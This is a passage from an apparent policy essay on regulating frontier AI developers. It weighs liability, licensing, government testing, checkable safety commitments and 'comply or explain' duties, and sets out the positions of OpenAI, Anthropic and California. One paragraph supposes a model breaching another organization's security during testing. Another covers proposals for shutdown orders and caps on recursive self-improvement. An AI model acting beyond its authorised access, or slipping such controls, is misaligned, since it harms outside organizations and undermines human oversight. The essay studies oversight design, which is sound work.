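Large companies can still use safety rules against smaller ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the concern that tougher rules could hinder OpenAI's competitors. This is a reason to set the thresholds carefully, but a weak reason to reject the rules, since a rule can be right even if it benefits the company that asked for it.

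### Liability, licensing and government testing

A government could skip commitments and make developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which knows its models best, and a company can't avoid it by wording its commitments carefully. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer with $50 billion in assets would pay at most a tenth of the damages for a $500 billion disaster, so it would have too little financial reason to prevent one. Victims would also have to show that the model contributed to the harm. Khan adds that OpenAI's version leaves out the standard of care and who may sue. Checkable commitments would help, because a court could compare what the company did with what it had said was necessary.

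Licensing applies before harm occurs. OpenAI itself publicly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But an official who grants licences needs criteria, and those criteria need triggers and measures just as commitments do. Without triggers and measures, the official has wide discretion. The US government showed how abruptly it can act in June 2026, when it used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

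Anthropic's proposal tries to limit this discretion. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Policymakers could also require it to go to court before acting. This licensing system relies heavily on the disclosures, so it would work less well if developers could write them vaguely.

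Direct government testing is the strongest alternative to private audits. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release and to certify private assessors. Khan questions the need for private assessors. The government usually relies on them when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers, and officials don't depend on those developers for fees.

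A rough calculation supports her. If five developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 30 reviews a year. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 staff-weeks to cover one question. At that rate, 30 reviews would occupy about 17 full-time people, or about 70 if each review covered four such questions. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year, which should pay for that many people. Biological tests and classified computing would cost extra, though, and she expects the hardest part to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay much more.

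Another weakness of OpenAI's version is that CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a shortage of staff would make a compulsory evaluation optional. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it was evaluating. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise but wants the agency to have the final say and publish the methods.

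Even a well-staffed agency could use testing to replace only some promises about what a model can do. Promises about conduct, such as a promise to pause, would still need to be worded clearly, and someone would need the right to see the records.

### Where the main participants stand

Governor Newsom's advisers laid much of the groundwork for SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, he commissioned a study, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose information under clear standards written by policymakers and others verify their claims. It also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. This safe harbour would cover the people checking companies' claims, unlike the one developers might seek for themselves.

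ARI thinks SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard and quotes the same study's finding that transparency alone is insufficient. It wants compulsory outside verification. It also wants agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into minimum standards, and to update the rules themselves, since Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree that it is out of date.

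In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues take a more gradual approach. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They also write that the law should not be the final step, and that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

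Their argument about evidence is a reason for frameworks to include more detail than SB 53 requires. If one company calls its safeguards "robust" and another calls its own "strong," regulators learn almost nothing about which approach works. They would learn more from comparable measurements, even if every company had chosen a different limit.

California's government now wants to go much further. Its November 2026 recommendations call for the state to set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and for independent testing and verification throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an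 AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These are only recommendations, but they mark a large change in a short time. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, covering developments up to June 2026, and found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law. It also concluded that shutdown requirements had lost support, but five months later California proposed one. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence that a strict rule can't pass now.

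OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had declined to support. One of his requests is close to checkable. If a model breaches another organization's security without permission during testing and accesses or damages its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. Replacing "promptly" with a number of hours would leave little room to dispute whether a developer had complied. OpenAI's June proposal is less exact about frameworks. Auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework, but Khan objects that this would not test whether the company's public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

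Anthropic comes closest to asking that commitments enable independent verification. It proposes that readers of a developer's risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with full access. Anthropic's own August report may not have met this demanding standard, given METR's concern about the public wording of "less than two."

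The proposal sets much looser requirements for the safety framework. A developer would have to describe how it evaluates risks, name the officer in charge and explain how it changes the framework, but it would not have to make its promises checkable. A company could therefore publish an excellent account of its current risks alongside a framework that commits it to very little.

Opponents of stricter mandates have a serious argument that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point for this reason. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.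 The Trump administration has sought a light federal law that would override state AI laws.

The argument that AI changes too fast for regulation is strong against rules that fix a particular test or safeguard, but weaker against a rule about how commitments are worded. A developer required to state its trigger, measure and deadline could still choose all three, and could change them with notice when the technology changed. The case for self-regulation also depends on outsiders being able to see whether it works, so its supporters have reason to want checkable commitments too.

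### How strict should the duty be?

The simplest design is a full duty, which requires every commitment on a listed subject to be checkable from the day the company publishes it. Companies could then no longer choose the easy, vague option in the opening example. But a full duty would be too strict for subjects that nobody can yet measure well, because a company would have to invent a number to obey the law, and people might then take that number too seriously.

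A "comply or explain" rule is less strict. Companies listed in London have long had to either follow a code of good governance or publicly explain why they depart from it. A developer under such a rule might write that it can't yet set a limit for long-range autonomy because existing tests give inconsistent results, but will publish one by June 30. Readers would learn more from that than from a promise to keep the risk "acceptable."

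The British experience suggests that companies won't always be so forthcoming. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. More of them followed the code over time, but those that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. If a vague explanation is as safe for a company as a vague promise, the incentive problem returns. A regulator would need the power to reject explanations without both a specific reason and a date for fixing the gap.

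The duty could also rise with risk, so that most of the expense falls on developers of the most dangerous models. A developer far from any dangerous capability would publish a short framework, while one whose models were approaching a threshold would have to make its commitments fully checkable and pay for outside verification. But if the stricter duty depended on the company's own conclusion that a model was dangerous, the company would have a reason to avoid that conclusion. The trigger should be something the company can't easily dispute, such as the computing power used in training or an outside evaluator's finding that the capability can't be ruled out. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so a law could use it to decide which models need outside evaluation, then use the evaluation's findings to decide whether the stricter duty applies.

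These designs suit different parts of a commitment. A full duty is reasonable for stating when a promise applies, who decides, by when and with what consequence, because a developer can already do this whatever the state of the science. Comply or explain suits the measure, since a company may not have a good one yet. The duty to pay for outside checks should rise with risk, because those checks account for most of the cost. A company near a dangerous threshold should also lose the option of explaining, because telling the public that the risk is unknown does not reduce it. If the company still cannot measure whether its safeguards work, it should have to hold the model back until an outside evaluator accepts other evidence.
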